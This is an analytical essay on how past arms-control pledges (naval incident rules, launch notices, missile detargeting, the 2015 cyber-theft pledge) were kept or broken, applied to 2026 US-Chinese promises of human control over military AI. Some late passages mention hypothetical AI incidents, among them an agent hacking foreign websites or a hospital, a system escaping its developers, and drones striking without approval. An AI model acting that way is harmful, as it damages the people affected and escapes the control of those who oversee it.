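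The annual reviews outlasted the Soviet Union. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) says that the two navies have missed only the meetings of 1994, 2004 and 2014. The US Navy used the 2016 meeting to complain about aggressive Russian flights near its ships (Stars and Stripes, *Navy chief Russia US affirm safety at sea pact amid increased incidents*, 2016). So a state can remain in such an agreement, attend its meetings and still behave in ways the agreement is supposed to prevent, but the other side knows what happened and has somebody to complain to.

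### Centres and launch notices

Much of the information that prevents false alarms is too routine to send from one leader to another. In 1983 a working group in the US Congress proposed centres in Washington and Moscow to handle it. The Soviet government at first refused to discuss such measures separately from a full arms treaty, and the two sides agreed on Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers only in September 1987. Translators and specialists at each centre exchange the notices that other agreements require. If one side stops sending them, the other will notice without waiting for a crisis.

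According to War on the Rocks, the two governments extended the centres' work in 2013 to crises involving information technology, including cyber incidents, and President Barack Obama used the hotline in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about cyber-enabled interference in the American election. A channel set up for nuclear emergencies can therefore also be used to complain about hacking. But hacking is harder to monitor than low flights, which a navy can see, so a government that complains about it may not know whether it has stopped. The US-Chinese channel for AI incidents, announced in September 2026, is likely to have the same weakness.

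The 1988 agreement on ballistic missile launches is much easier to check. Each side must give at least 24 hours' notice before launching an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. Early-warning systems can detect the launch, so a state that failed to give notice would be caught within minutes and would have frightened a nuclear-armed rival for no benefit.

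Alberque and colleagues found no reports of disruption since the agreement took effect. Russia says it kept sending notices after February 2023, when it stopped implementing New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons. In 2024 it notified Washington before firing its new Oreshnik missile at Ukraine. New START expired in February 2026, and Alberque and colleagues take the absence of accusations since then as a sign that both sides still comply with the notification agreement. This is reasonable but indirect evidence, because most compliance information is confidential and governments sometimes keep quiet about violations.

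It is also unclear how much the agreement changed. A government testing a missile already has a strong interest in making sure nobody mistakes the test for an attack, so the agreement is what Downs and colleagues call shallow. It is still useful because it specifies what information states should send, when and to whom.

More ambitious plans failed. In 1995, Russian officers mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American missile attack, which increased interest in sharing more information. Five years later, the two governments agreed to set up a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would share data from their early-warning systems around the clock. A companion agreement would have extended launch notices to shorter-range missiles and space rockets. Talks on carrying out these plans stalled over American missile defence, funding, liability and taxes,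 and the governments eventually gave up. The 1988 agreement survived, possibly because it didn't require either side to reveal what its sensors could detect.

### The US-Chinese versions

The United States and China have reached several agreements on the same subjects. Alberque and colleagues describe most of the provisions and weaknesses below. The U.S. Naval Institute notes that the 1998 agreement left out the American-Soviet system of signals.

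| Agreement | What it provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, 1998 | Annual meetings on safety at sea, with working groups | No rules of conduct or signals |
| Defence Telephone Link, 2008 | Calls between the two militaries, with 48 hours' notice except in emergencies | Chinese officers need political approval to talk |
| Notification of major military activities, 2014 | A framework for exchanging information voluntarily | No specific activity that either side must announce |
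| Rules for air and sea encounters, 2014, extended in 2015 | Prohibited behaviour, signals and emergency channels, much like the 1972 rules | China does not apply them in waters it claims |
| Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, 2014 (with other Pacific navies) | Standard signals for ships that meet unexpectedly | China excludes its coast guard |

By 2015, the United States and China had rules on paper that were fairly close to the American-Soviet ones. The newer rules worked less well, partly because the two countries disagree about whether predictable encounters are desirable. American ships and aircraft regularly conduct surveillance near the Chinese coast. According to a National Defense University study, China regards these operations as hostile and harasses them to raise their costs and risks. If so, a rule that makes encounters safer also makes American surveillance easier, and China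 gives up some leverage by following it. The Soviet Union had less reason to see the rules this way, because its own navy operated all over the world and benefited from the same protection.

Most of this account of Chinese motives comes from American sources. In a 2025 white paper quoted by Alberque and colleagues, Beijing says that it favours preventing crises and accuses others of calling for lower nuclear risks while creating crises. On this view, the American ship should prevent a dangerous encounter by staying away.

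American officials have had their own objections. Pedrozo, a retired US Navy captain who worked on the 1998 negotiations, argued that an agreement modeled on the American-Soviet one would raise the Chinese navy's status and give Beijing a chance to extract concessions on surveillance. Sources differ on which side disliked the Cold War associations. Alberque and colleagues say that China rejected that model because it implied hostility, while the U.S. Naval Institute says that the American delegation kept the words "incidents at sea" out of the title of the 1998 agreement for much the same reason.

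A second problem has been the suspension of contact for political reasons. The US Defense Department says that China uses military contacts to reward or punish Washington instead of treating them as valuable in themselves. China cut off all defence engagements in August 2022 and refused most senior contact until Xi and Biden met in November 2023. Its officials refused American calls during the balloon incident of February 2023. But senior officers used the link successfully in 2018, and China made its first call on it in 2019.

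Other countries suspend channels too. Russia suspended an agreement with the United States on avoiding air incidents over Syria in June 2017, but the two militaries soon resumed using it. Their aircraft were still flying in the same airspace, so both had an immediate reason to talk. A hotline for rare emergencies is easier to give up, since a government can leave it unanswered for months without visible harm before needing it.

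The third problem is disputed water. The United States says that foreign militaries may gather intelligence in an exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from a coast. China says that it may restrict them there. When Washington tried to apply the 2014 and 2015 rules in the South China Sea, Beijing replied that they didn't cover waters where it claims sovereignty. The 1988 collisions off Crimea suggest that this problem isn't unique to China, because the American-Soviet rules also failed where the two sides disagreed about who had a right to be there. A government could similarly use the word "major" in the Trump-Xi agreement to argue that the agreement doesn't cover a disputed case.

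Rules that both sides accept may still not apply to the people causing the trouble. In March 2009, five Chinese vessels interfered with the USNS Impeccable, an American surveillance ship. One was a navy ship, two belonged to civilian agencies and two were commercial cargo vessels. The cargo vessels took the most dangerous actions, trying to snag the cable the Impeccable was towing and then stopping in front of the ship. Pedrozo points out that an agreement between the two navies would not have applied to the cargo vessels.

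China has no agreement with the United States on notice of missile launches, although it has had one with Russia since 2009. Alberque and colleagues suggest that China may fear that giving notice would help American intelligence prepare to observe its tests. Yet China reportedly notified the United States, Australia, France, Japan and New Zealand before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024, its first such test since 1980. It did not promise to give notice of future tests.

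### What the lasting agreements share

The agreements that lasted shared some features. People with similar jobs usually dealt with each other, whether naval officers or the staff of the risk reduction centres. Alberque and colleagues think this may have protected the 1972 agreement from political pressures. Frequent use also helped, because it gave both sides practice and made a missing notice easy to spot. Each side could observe the other's conduct, and none of the agreements limited how many ships or missiles a state could have, so a state could comply without falling behind in an arms race. The hotline was the main exception to frequent use, but it required so little that neither government had much reason to abandon it.

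A small declaration on human control would also leave force levels alone. The two militaries could add regular meetings where the officers responsible for command systems review specific incidents, much as the navies did. The difficulty is that each side would struggle to observe the other's conduct, since the target of a strike can't tell whether a person approved it.

These features aren't enough to make an agreement work. The US-Chinese maritime talks also brought professionals together, sometimes as often as 40 times a year, and dealt with behaviour that both sides could see without limiting either fleet. But the two sides did not both want the encounters to go smoothly. Frequent, friendly use of an agreement may therefore result partly from common interests, which copying the meetings would not create.

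Surviving agreements are also a biased sample, which is another reason for caution. Anyone who studies only the hotline, the 1972 rules and the 1988 notices will find that small agreements last. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) look at failed attempts at arms control as well as successful ones, and doing the same here makes the record look worse. India and Pakistan agreed in 2005 to announce ballistic missile tests, but each has complained that the other missed some. The agreement doesn't cover cruise missiles, and when India accidentally fired one into Pakistan in 2022, it did not use its hotlines to warn Pakistan and acknowledged the launch only 48 hours later. Russia began sending launch notices in 2004 under the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary agreement with more than 140 members, but stopped in 2008, complaining that the United States wasn't complying.

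India and Pakistan have nevertheless exchanged lists of their nuclear facilities every year since 1992, through several serious crises. Rivals can evidently keep one small promise for decades while keeping another badly. There are too few cases to say with much confidence how much the design of the promises explains the difference.

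## Past pledges that could not be checked

When Russia promised in 1994 to stop aiming its missiles at the United States, Washington had to take its word for it, because no satellite can detect which coordinates a missile's computer holds. A promise about who makes a decision inside a command system would be about as hard for outsiders to check. Rivals have made several promises of this kind since the 1980s. One helped take thousands of nuclear warheads out of service, and another may have had no effect.

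Governments watch each other's political promises even when they have no right to inspect. U.S. officials preparing the State Department's annual review for Congress, *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), weigh much the same evidence as they would for a treaty, including intelligence. They reserve the word "violate" for legal obligations and say that a state fails to "adhere" to a political one. When the facts or the wording are too unclear for a verdict, the department records an "adherence concern", as it will often have to do for a promise that nobody can check.

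### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991 and 1992

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced on television that the United States would give up most of its tactical nuclear weapons, which are shorter-range weapons meant for use on or near a battlefield. He promised to destroy all US nuclear artillery shells and nuclear warheads for short-range ballistic missiles, and to remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft. The United States would do this whatever Moscow did, but he invited Mikhail Gorbachev to "go down this road with us".

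Gorbachev replied eight days later that the Soviet Union would eliminate its nuclear mines, artillery shells and tactical missile warheads, and move its navy's tactical weapons into central storage. In January 1992 Boris Yeltsin, by then president of an independent Russia, adopted these promises and added some figures. For example, Russia would eliminate a third of the sea-based weapons and half of the air-launched ones.

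Neither Washington nor Moscow signed anything or agreed to inspections as part of the nuclear initiatives of 1991 and 1992. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992* (Sokov and Potter, 2018) presents this as an advantage, since a president can take such steps without a vote in the legislature. It credits the initiatives with deep reductions in tactical nuclear weapons and recommends the approach when formal negotiations face strong resistance.

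Bush gave up less than the list suggests. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*, the US military's Joint Staff had already recommended getting rid of nuclear artillery shells. They were expensive and trouble-prone, and more accurate conventional weapons had made them largely obsolete. The Pentagon's civilian policy staff strongly opposed this. After Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991, Bush concluded that instability in the Soviet Union was itself a serious threat. American withdrawals gave Moscow a reason to gather up its own scattered warheads while it still controlled them.

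In signalling theory, giving up obsolete weapons proves little about a state's intentions. Bush may not have needed to prove much, because Soviet leaders had their own reasons to worry about losing warheads as their country broke up. Each side wanted to do roughly what it promised, and the other's announcement made it easier to do so quickly.

Both governments carried out much of what they had promised. Bush announced in July 1992 that the American withdrawals were complete, and by then Russia had brought home the tactical warheads that the Soviet Union had kept in other republics. Russia's foreign ministry said in 2018 that the country had cut its tactical arsenal by 75% and put the rest in central storage. American officials assessed in 2020 that Russia had moved its warheads to fewer sites and had probably made the reductions it declared. But Russia has never published its starting total,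 so outsiders cannot calculate how many warheads the 75% represents. The Arms Control Association's *Arms Control and Proliferation Profile* gives an independent estimate of 1,480 Russian non-strategic warheads in mid-2025.

The dispute is about whether Russia's ground forces gave up all their nuclear warheads, as promised. In 2003 the commander of Russia's missile troops and artillery told the Russian press that his men still trained to carry out nuclear strikes. In 2005 a defence ministry general told American officials that he could not say Russia would implement all its pledges. In 2019 the ministry noted on its website that the Iskander, a short-range missile then replacing an older model, could carry a nuclear warhead. The United States concluded in 2020 that Russia no longer felt bound by this part of the promise. Russia had said in its 2018 statement that the initiatives were not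 legally binding but "continue to be relevant to us".

Much of the public evidence against Russia therefore came from its own officers, who had begun to say openly that they wanted tactical nuclear weapons. Russia's conventional forces had shrunk since 1991, and in 2008 the chief of its General Staff described these weapons as a counterweight to NATO's large conventional forces in Europe. The pledge seems to have failed where the Russian military's interests had changed. A wider review of American findings since 1984, New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (2020), similarly relates Moscow's record to its relations with the United States, which went from Cold War tension to relaxation and back.

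Vague wording made the dispute harder to settle. The main sources for the pledges are speeches, and neither government precisely defined "eliminating" a warhead or "withdrawing" it to central storage. The United States also changed its assessment. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*, a later State Department review found Russia to be meeting its obligations under the initiatives. Officials might have received new intelligence or read the pledges differently, but the public has no way to tell. The 2023 edition of the department's compliance report moved the subject to a separate report to the Senate, and the 2025 edition has no chapter on it.

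### Missiles aimed at the ocean

The detargeting pledge is more like a promise about human control because it concerned a setting inside a command system and left every weapon in place. On 14 January 1994, Yeltsin and President Bill Clinton announced in Moscow that they would order their forces to detarget their strategic nuclear missiles by 30 May. According to their declaration, reprinted in the *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* on govinfo, the two countries would no longer operate nuclear forces day to day "in a manner that presumes they are adversaries".

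According to the Federation of American Scientists, three of the four American missile types carried no target information under the pledge. The fourth, the Minuteman III, had an older computer that needed a constant reference to stay aligned, so the Air Force gave it targets in the open ocean. Crews could restore the real targets in seconds to minutes. The other side would not see the change, because the missile would stay in the same silo or submarine.

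In 1994, *Nukes Without Targets* in The Moscow Times reported that some observers called the agreement "purely symbolic" and "totally unverifiable". *Strategic Detargeting*, another article in the same newspaper, noted that neither country had let outsiders confirm the new settings.

Defenders of detargeting mostly claimed that it would limit the damage from an accident, because a missile launched by mistake would fall into the sea. Few claimed that it would prevent a deliberate attack. The Moscow Times took the argument about accidents seriously at a time when American officials feared that the Russian government might lose control of a nuclear weapon. The pledge also symbolized better relations, and President Clinton's press secretary called it a confidence-building measure, as the Minnesota Daily reported in 1997.

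Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command at the Brookings Institution, said that Russian missiles launched by accident would automatically go back to their previous targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) Detargeting' Pledge* (1997). If he was right, Russia could keep its detargeting pledge and the United States would still get no protection from the accident the pledge was meant to guard against. A pledge of human control has the same weakness. A drone may wait for a person's approval in normal operation, but its default when it loses contact with that person could be to attack.

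Even so, both sides may well have kept the detargeting pledge without inspections, because cheating would have brought little benefit. A government that can retarget its missiles in a minute gains almost nothing by secretly keeping them aimed in peacetime, and if one launched by accident, it would much rather the missile land in the ocean than start a nuclear war. But because retargeting was so quick, the pledge also offered little protection in a crisis, when a government preparing to fire would enter the targets again.

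The political risk was that leaders would overstate the pledge. J. Michael Waller, a critic of the agreement, testified to a House subcommittee in 1997 about the Clinton administration's claims that no nuclear missiles were targeted against the United States (Waller (1997), in *Russian Nuclear Missile De-Targeting and the Presidential Narrative*). The Federation of American Scientists' *Mutual Detargeting* lists an item of defence legislation on presidential certifications about Russia's missiles. A president could certify what Russia had promised, but not how its guidance computers were set.

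Even leaders were sometimes confused about what they had pledged. In May 1997 Yeltsin announced in Paris that Russia would remove the warheads from missiles aimed at NATO countries. His aides quickly explained that he meant Russia would stop aiming the missiles at those countries. Removing the warheads would have disarmed part of Russia's nuclear force, while the aides' version extended an existing promise that no one could check.

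The United States and China made a similar announcement in June 1998. About a week later, a Pentagon spokesman said that nobody had worked out the details and that American missiles had not pointed at any country since 1994, according to briefing notes in the Federation of American Scientists' *Mutual Detargeting News*. The American half of the agreement therefore required no change. The agreement is an uncomfortable precedent for the statements on human control, because it involved the same two countries and a setting that neither could inspect on the other's missiles.

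### The promise not to steal trade secrets

On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not hack into computers to steal intellectual property for commercial advantage or "knowingly support" anyone who did. Hacking leaves traces on the victim's network, so outsiders could observe some of it, which they could not do with a missile's target settings. A private company soon tried to measure the hacking.

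*Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security firm FireEye, examined 72 groups that the firm suspected of operating from China or supporting Chinese state interests. In data going back to early 2013, it counted 262 successful break-ins, 182 of them on American organisations' networks and 80 elsewhere. The number of active break-ins per month fell sharply over the period. A simple comparison of 2013 with 2016 makes the pledge look like a success.

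But the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye noticed that activity dropped further shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, possibly because Beijing wanted to avoid bad publicity. Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 of the groups still broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. FireEye concluded that the agreement was one event in a longer series of changes.

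The firm offers several other explanations. Xi was reorganising the Chinese military and centralising its cyber forces, while his anti-corruption campaign discouraged officials from using state resources for their own projects. Researchers had also publicly exposed Chinese hacking. In May 2014 the United States indicted five Chinese military officers for commercial espionage, the first such charges against employees of a foreign government. In 2015 Obama authorised sanctions on foreign hackers, and newspapers reported shortly before Xi's visit that officials were preparing to impose them on Chinese companies.

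The timing of the decline fits the indictments better than the pledge, and MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reports that John Carlin, then the Justice Department's top national security official, pointed to the indictments when explaining it. But the military reforms began at about the same time, so the timing doesn't prove that the indictments caused the decline. The pledge may still have helped, because if Beijing was already cutting back under pressure, a joint promise could have given it a dignified way to continue. The threat of sanctions may have been needed to get the promise at all.

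FireEye's figures cover only the activity the firm could see, which depended on who its customers were, and they count network intrusions rather than thefts. Groups that became more careful would disappear from the data even if they kept hacking. FireEye described the remaining threat as smaller but "more focused, calculated, and still successful". In 2013 the company had published the best-known exposure of Chinese military hacking, so its finding that exposure mattered reflected well on its own work.

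The most serious difficulty was deciding what counted as a breach. The pledge allowed ordinary espionage for national security but prohibited theft for commercial gain. In one case, a group returned in early 2016 to an American software company's network that it had first entered in 2012, and looked at files on a navigation project without taking any. Navigation technology is useful to both an air force and a manufacturer. FireEye says that analysts often can't classify such an intrusion without knowing how the data was later used, and victims rarely find that out. It also doubts that the Chinese state directed all 72 groups to the same degree, since they included contractors and criminals as well as soldiers. A government could therefore say that it had not "knowingly" supported the thieves.

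American officials eventually accused China publicly of breaking its pledge. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China was well outside the bounds of the agreement. The following month the Justice Department charged two Chinese nationals with conducting a long hacking campaign in association with China's Ministry of State Security, and Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said the conduct violated China's commitment. China denied the accusation. By then the two governments were in a trade war, which made China less inclined to restrain itself to please the United States and American officials more willing to complain in public.

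The pledge still helped the accusers. States have always spied on each other's companies, and before 2015 Chinese officials could reply that Americans spied too. Afterwards, American prosecutors could cite Xi's promise. The United States can also impose penalties over a political promise, as it did in 2021 by sanctioning three Chinese entities for exporting sensitive goods. The Arms Control Association mentions those sanctions alongside the State Department's finding that China had not kept a 2000 promise to stop helping other countries develop nuclear-capable missiles. But such penalties need evidence, and exports and hacking leave more of it than a decision inside a command post does.

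### The sentence about nuclear war

In November 1985 Gorbachev and President Ronald Reagan met for the first time, in Geneva, and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Reagan had been using the line since 1982. It was more controversial then than it sounds now, because each leader was publicly contradicting some of his own side. Under Pentagon guidance that reached the press in 1982, American forces were supposed to be able to prevail even in a long nuclear war, and Soviet military writers had also discussed winning one.

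Two years after Geneva, Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated all their countries' intermediate-range land-based missiles and let each side inspect the other. The sentence they had agreed on at Geneva may have helped by telling officials in both capitals what their leaders wanted. But Gorbachev had economic reasons to reduce military spending, and Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons long before Geneva. These motives could explain both the sentence and the treaty, so it is hard to say whether the sentence led to the treaty.

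Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin repeated the sentence in June 2021. On 3 January 2022, the leaders of China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States adopted it together for the first time. Their statement also renewed the earlier detargeting promises, declaring that none of the five aimed its nuclear weapons at another state.

Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later. On 27 February Putin ordered his nuclear forces onto special alert, and in September he warned that Russia would use all available means to defend its territory and said he was not bluffing. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* notes that the invasion left the prospects for new arms control talks and US-Russian risk reduction uncertain.

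It isn't obvious that Russia broke the promise. The sentence does not mention threats, alerts or conventional invasions, and a government can threaten its neighbours, raise its alert level and expand its arsenal while still affirming it. Putin could also argue that he was trying to prevent a nuclear war by frightening NATO out of intervening. Russia has not used a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, but fear of the consequences and pressure from other countries, including China, are more likely reasons than the January 2022 statement.

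This is probably why the sentence has lasted. The leaders of the United States, China and Russia repeated it in Shenzhen in November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. Talks among the five powers have also survived the war, and the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* describes the second Trump administration as pursuing some of its goals through them. Diplomats in those talks already agree on the sentence, but its survival is very weak evidence of how any of the five would behave in a crisis.

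### A treaty that nobody could check

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 suggests that these pledges would have been weak even if they had been law. It is a binding treaty that prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to draft it, joined it, and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of employees. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit to the programme until 1992, under Yeltsin.

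Baker gives three reasons why weak verification encourages cheating. A state has less fear of getting caught, it has more reason to cheat in case others already are, and the others are less likely to stop it. The second reason seems to have mattered in the Soviet case. Ken Alibek, deputy head of the programme's main organisation, later said he had believed the United States was secretly doing the same until he visited American sites in 1991 and found nothing. American compliance had not reassured him because he could not see it. By contrast, Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest inspection systems for nuclear treaties, although weaker ones missed secret facilities.

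A treaty without agreed means of establishing facts can also attract accusations that nobody can resolve. In 2022 Russia used the convention's complaints procedure against the United States, and the State Department called the complaint a bad-faith attempt to justify the war in Ukraine. The department has continued to report on Russia. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Language in the 2019 report* (2019), Russia was the only country in the convention chapter of the department's 2018 report. The 2025 edition also covers China, North Korea and Iran.

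### How a human-control pledge compares

Of the past pledges, detargeting is the most similar to a promise of human control over military AI. A military could turn off a human-approval requirement as quickly and invisibly as it could retarget a missile. Both promises are better suited to preventing accidents than deliberate attacks. The main difference is how much delay they cause. Aiming missiles at the ocean would have delayed a launch by perhaps a minute, at a time when nobody expected to fire. Requiring human approval could delay every strike in a war, so a military would have a stronger reason to drop it.

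The parties to the cyber pledge had to separate commercial theft from ordinary espionage, much as the United States and China would have to separate "major" military actions from minor ones. In both cases, a leader can also blame a subordinate for a violation. But the victims of hacking could at least count the intrusions, while a count of air strikes would not show how many a person had approved.

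As with the withdrawals of 1991, leaders can make a human-control pledge on their own, without a vote or a long negotiation, and its terms can be just as undefined. A state could also act first, as Bush did, for example by publishing an order that requires human approval for certain decisions. But this would not produce the physical evidence that the withdrawals did. Sailors notice when a ship no longer carries nuclear weapons, because it no longer needs guards or special storage for them, while a command post with a human check may look the same as one without.

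Like the 1985 sentence, the broadest version of a human-control pledge states a principle that no leader wants to oppose and sets out no procedure. Such a pledge could therefore last for decades without anyone being able to show that it had affected a decision.

| Pledge | Cost to the signer | What a rival could observe | Measured effect | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear withdrawals, 1991–92 | Moderate: real weapons, but many were obsolete or hard to keep secure | Some movements and storage sites, but not warhead numbers | Large reductions on both sides, partly for other reasons | Mixed: Russia kept some pledges, but by Washington's 2020 account had dropped the one on ground forces |
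| Detargeting, 1994 | Almost none: crews can restore targets in seconds to minutes | Nothing | None that anyone could measure | Five powers reaffirmed it in 2022, but a state can reverse it unseen |
| Commercial cyber theft, 2015 | Moderate for China, which gave up a source of technology if it complied | Many intrusions, but rarely their purpose or who ordered them | Fewer intrusions, but the decline began over a year earlier | About three years before senior US officials openly said China had broken it |
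| "A nuclear war cannot be won", 1985 and 2022 | Almost none, apart from contradicting some military planners in 1985 | Nothing short of a nuclear war | None that anyone can separate from other causes | Leaders still repeat it after four decades, including a major war |

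## What the United States, China and Russia have said about human control

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised human control over every important step towards using a nuclear weapon. Four years later, the latest promise between the United States and China was a few sentences in a television interview. The statements made over this period differ in which decisions they cover and how much they require a person to do.

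### From the 2022 paper to Lima

In a joint paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the three Western nuclear powers promised to maintain "human control and involvement" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on using nuclear weapons. "Informing" presumably covers early warning and intelligence analysis, and "executing" the steps between a leader's order and the launch. If software wrongly classified a satellite reading as a missile launch, this promise would require a person to take part in the assessment before it reached the president, but the paper does not specify how much that person must do.

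These three governments are allies, so their agreement is little evidence of what adversaries can agree on. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly invited China and Russia to make a similar statement.

China partly agreed six months later. When Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted by War on the Rocks. Both governments included the point in their readouts, the summaries each side publishes after a meeting. The Lima sentence is much narrower than the 2022 paper because it covers only the decision and leaves out the warnings and analysis behind it.

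Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, acknowledged at the time that neither country was about to hand control of its nuclear weapons to AI. The Lima promise was therefore shallow, in Downs and colleagues' sense of the word. Sullivan saw its value in the longer term, as a basis for more work on nuclear risks.

The United States and China were still slow to agree on the sentence about human control. Fudan University traces their AI dialogue to a meeting between Biden and Xi in San Francisco in November 2023, a year before the agreement. In July 2024, Beijing suspended talks on nuclear arms control in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. Even a promise that changes nobody's plans can take a long time to agree on when one government is withholding cooperation for other reasons.

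### Beijing and Washington in 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI at their summit in Beijing in May 2026. According to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026), Bessent said that the two countries would establish a protocol for AI safety, and that they could talk because the United States was "in the lead". On the second day, neither government had produced much of a readout of that day's talks. A speaker at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Making Sense of the Trump Xi Summit* briefing said that analysts had mostly interviews with Bessent and other American officials.

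Beijing confirmed part of Bessent's account five days after his interview. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said the two leaders had agreed to a dialogue between their governments on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance* treated this as confirming Bessent's announcement. But Guo spoke of a dialogue, while Bessent had spoken of a protocol, which suggests agreed procedures.

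The subject of human control came up again in September, when Xi visited the White House. Trump lowered expectations beforehand, saying that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026, citing Bloomberg).

The two governments then emphasised different things. According to the Chinese readout, Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026) ("Xi Jinping holds talks with US President Trump"), Xi told Trump that humans must keep control of AI technology. He was discussing how to prevent misuse of AI and make it serve human progress, and the passage does not mention weapons. The lines of the American readout that War on the Rocks quotes announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with another exchange by November, and a communication channel for SI incidents.

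War on the Rocks considers Xi's phrase an echo of the Lima sentence. The two are similar, but the Lima sentence concerns one decision, while Xi's phrase concerns a whole technology and could apply to hacking tools, chatbots or a system that escapes its developers. War on the Rocks also says that China sees AI risks partly as threats to the regime and the party. A Chinese official who wants AI under human control may therefore be thinking as much of software the party cannot supervise as of a drone that attacks by itself.

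The two governments also differed on whether they had agreed on a name for AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, both leaders had adopted the term "super intelligence". CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry said only that it "attaches importance" to Trump's use of the term. As with the "protocol" in May, the American account of a joint position went further than the Chinese one.

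The incident channel is the most practical result of the September summit, but most of its details were still missing two months later. Bessent said that either government should be able to alert the other quickly to a serious incident involving its models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that no public statement explained who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or how the recipient of an alert should respond. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article that EconoTimes cites, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

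Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that each government would first need rules requiring its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other about them. He thought a likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on incidents that do grave damage, such as an AI system accidentally hacking a hospital and forcing it to close.

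These examples mostly involve software that AI companies build and test. A promise of human control over military decisions would need a channel for a different event, such as an unapproved strike by a deployed weapon. Melanie Sisson divides possible incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI, and an unapproved strike fits neither description well. A government might also be reluctant to report such a strike through a channel that others use to discuss commercial models, since the report would reveal how its weapons work. Triolo says more generally that how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

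In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. EconoTimes points out that China's public summary did not list those subjects. Bessent also said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. A week after the speech, the governments had not announced a date for the November exchange, and they do not appear to have announced since that it took place.

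### What Bessent and Xinhua said about Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the afternoon of 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that they had agreed it would be good to have at least minimal guardrails on AI. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, Trump said they had not discussed definitions. The exchange appears in 張 (2026), *特朗普：APEC之行意義重大 周五將白宮召開記者會* ("Trump: APEC trip highly significant"), and in a Romanian news report, *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi* ("Trump has revealed what he discussed with Xi Jinping in private").

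A day later Bessent gave CNBC a much more specific account. Trump said at a press conference the same day that he and Xi had agreed to implement some "joint guardrails", Frudd reports. The Epoch Times, which published Frudd's article, asked the White House for more detail but had received no reply by publication.

Bessent described the agreement in three ways, each of which would lead to a different rule. He said that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

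Suppose a general, advised by software, orders 500 drones into an area where they select and attack targets on their own. The operation satisfies the last of Bessent's phrases because a human launched it, but it breaks the rule about "any military decisions" because no human takes part in choosing individual targets. Whether the drones are "autonomous for major military actions" depends on whether "action" means the whole offensive or a single strike.

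| Wording | A general starts the offensive on software's advice | The drones choose their own targets | A ship's gun fires automatically at an incoming missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans involved in "any military decisions" | Allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| AI not "autonomous for major military actions" | Allowed | Unclear | Probably allowed |
| No "major military operation" launched without a human | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
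| AI always "under human control" (Xinhua) | Probably allowed | Unclear | Unclear |

"Involved" is also a weaker word than the "control" that the two countries affirmed at Lima. An officer who was only told that an attack had begun might count as involved. The military lawyers and commanders who would have to apply the agreement have nothing more exact to work from than this spoken answer, although Bessent was probably summarising from memory and it may be unfair to examine his words this closely.

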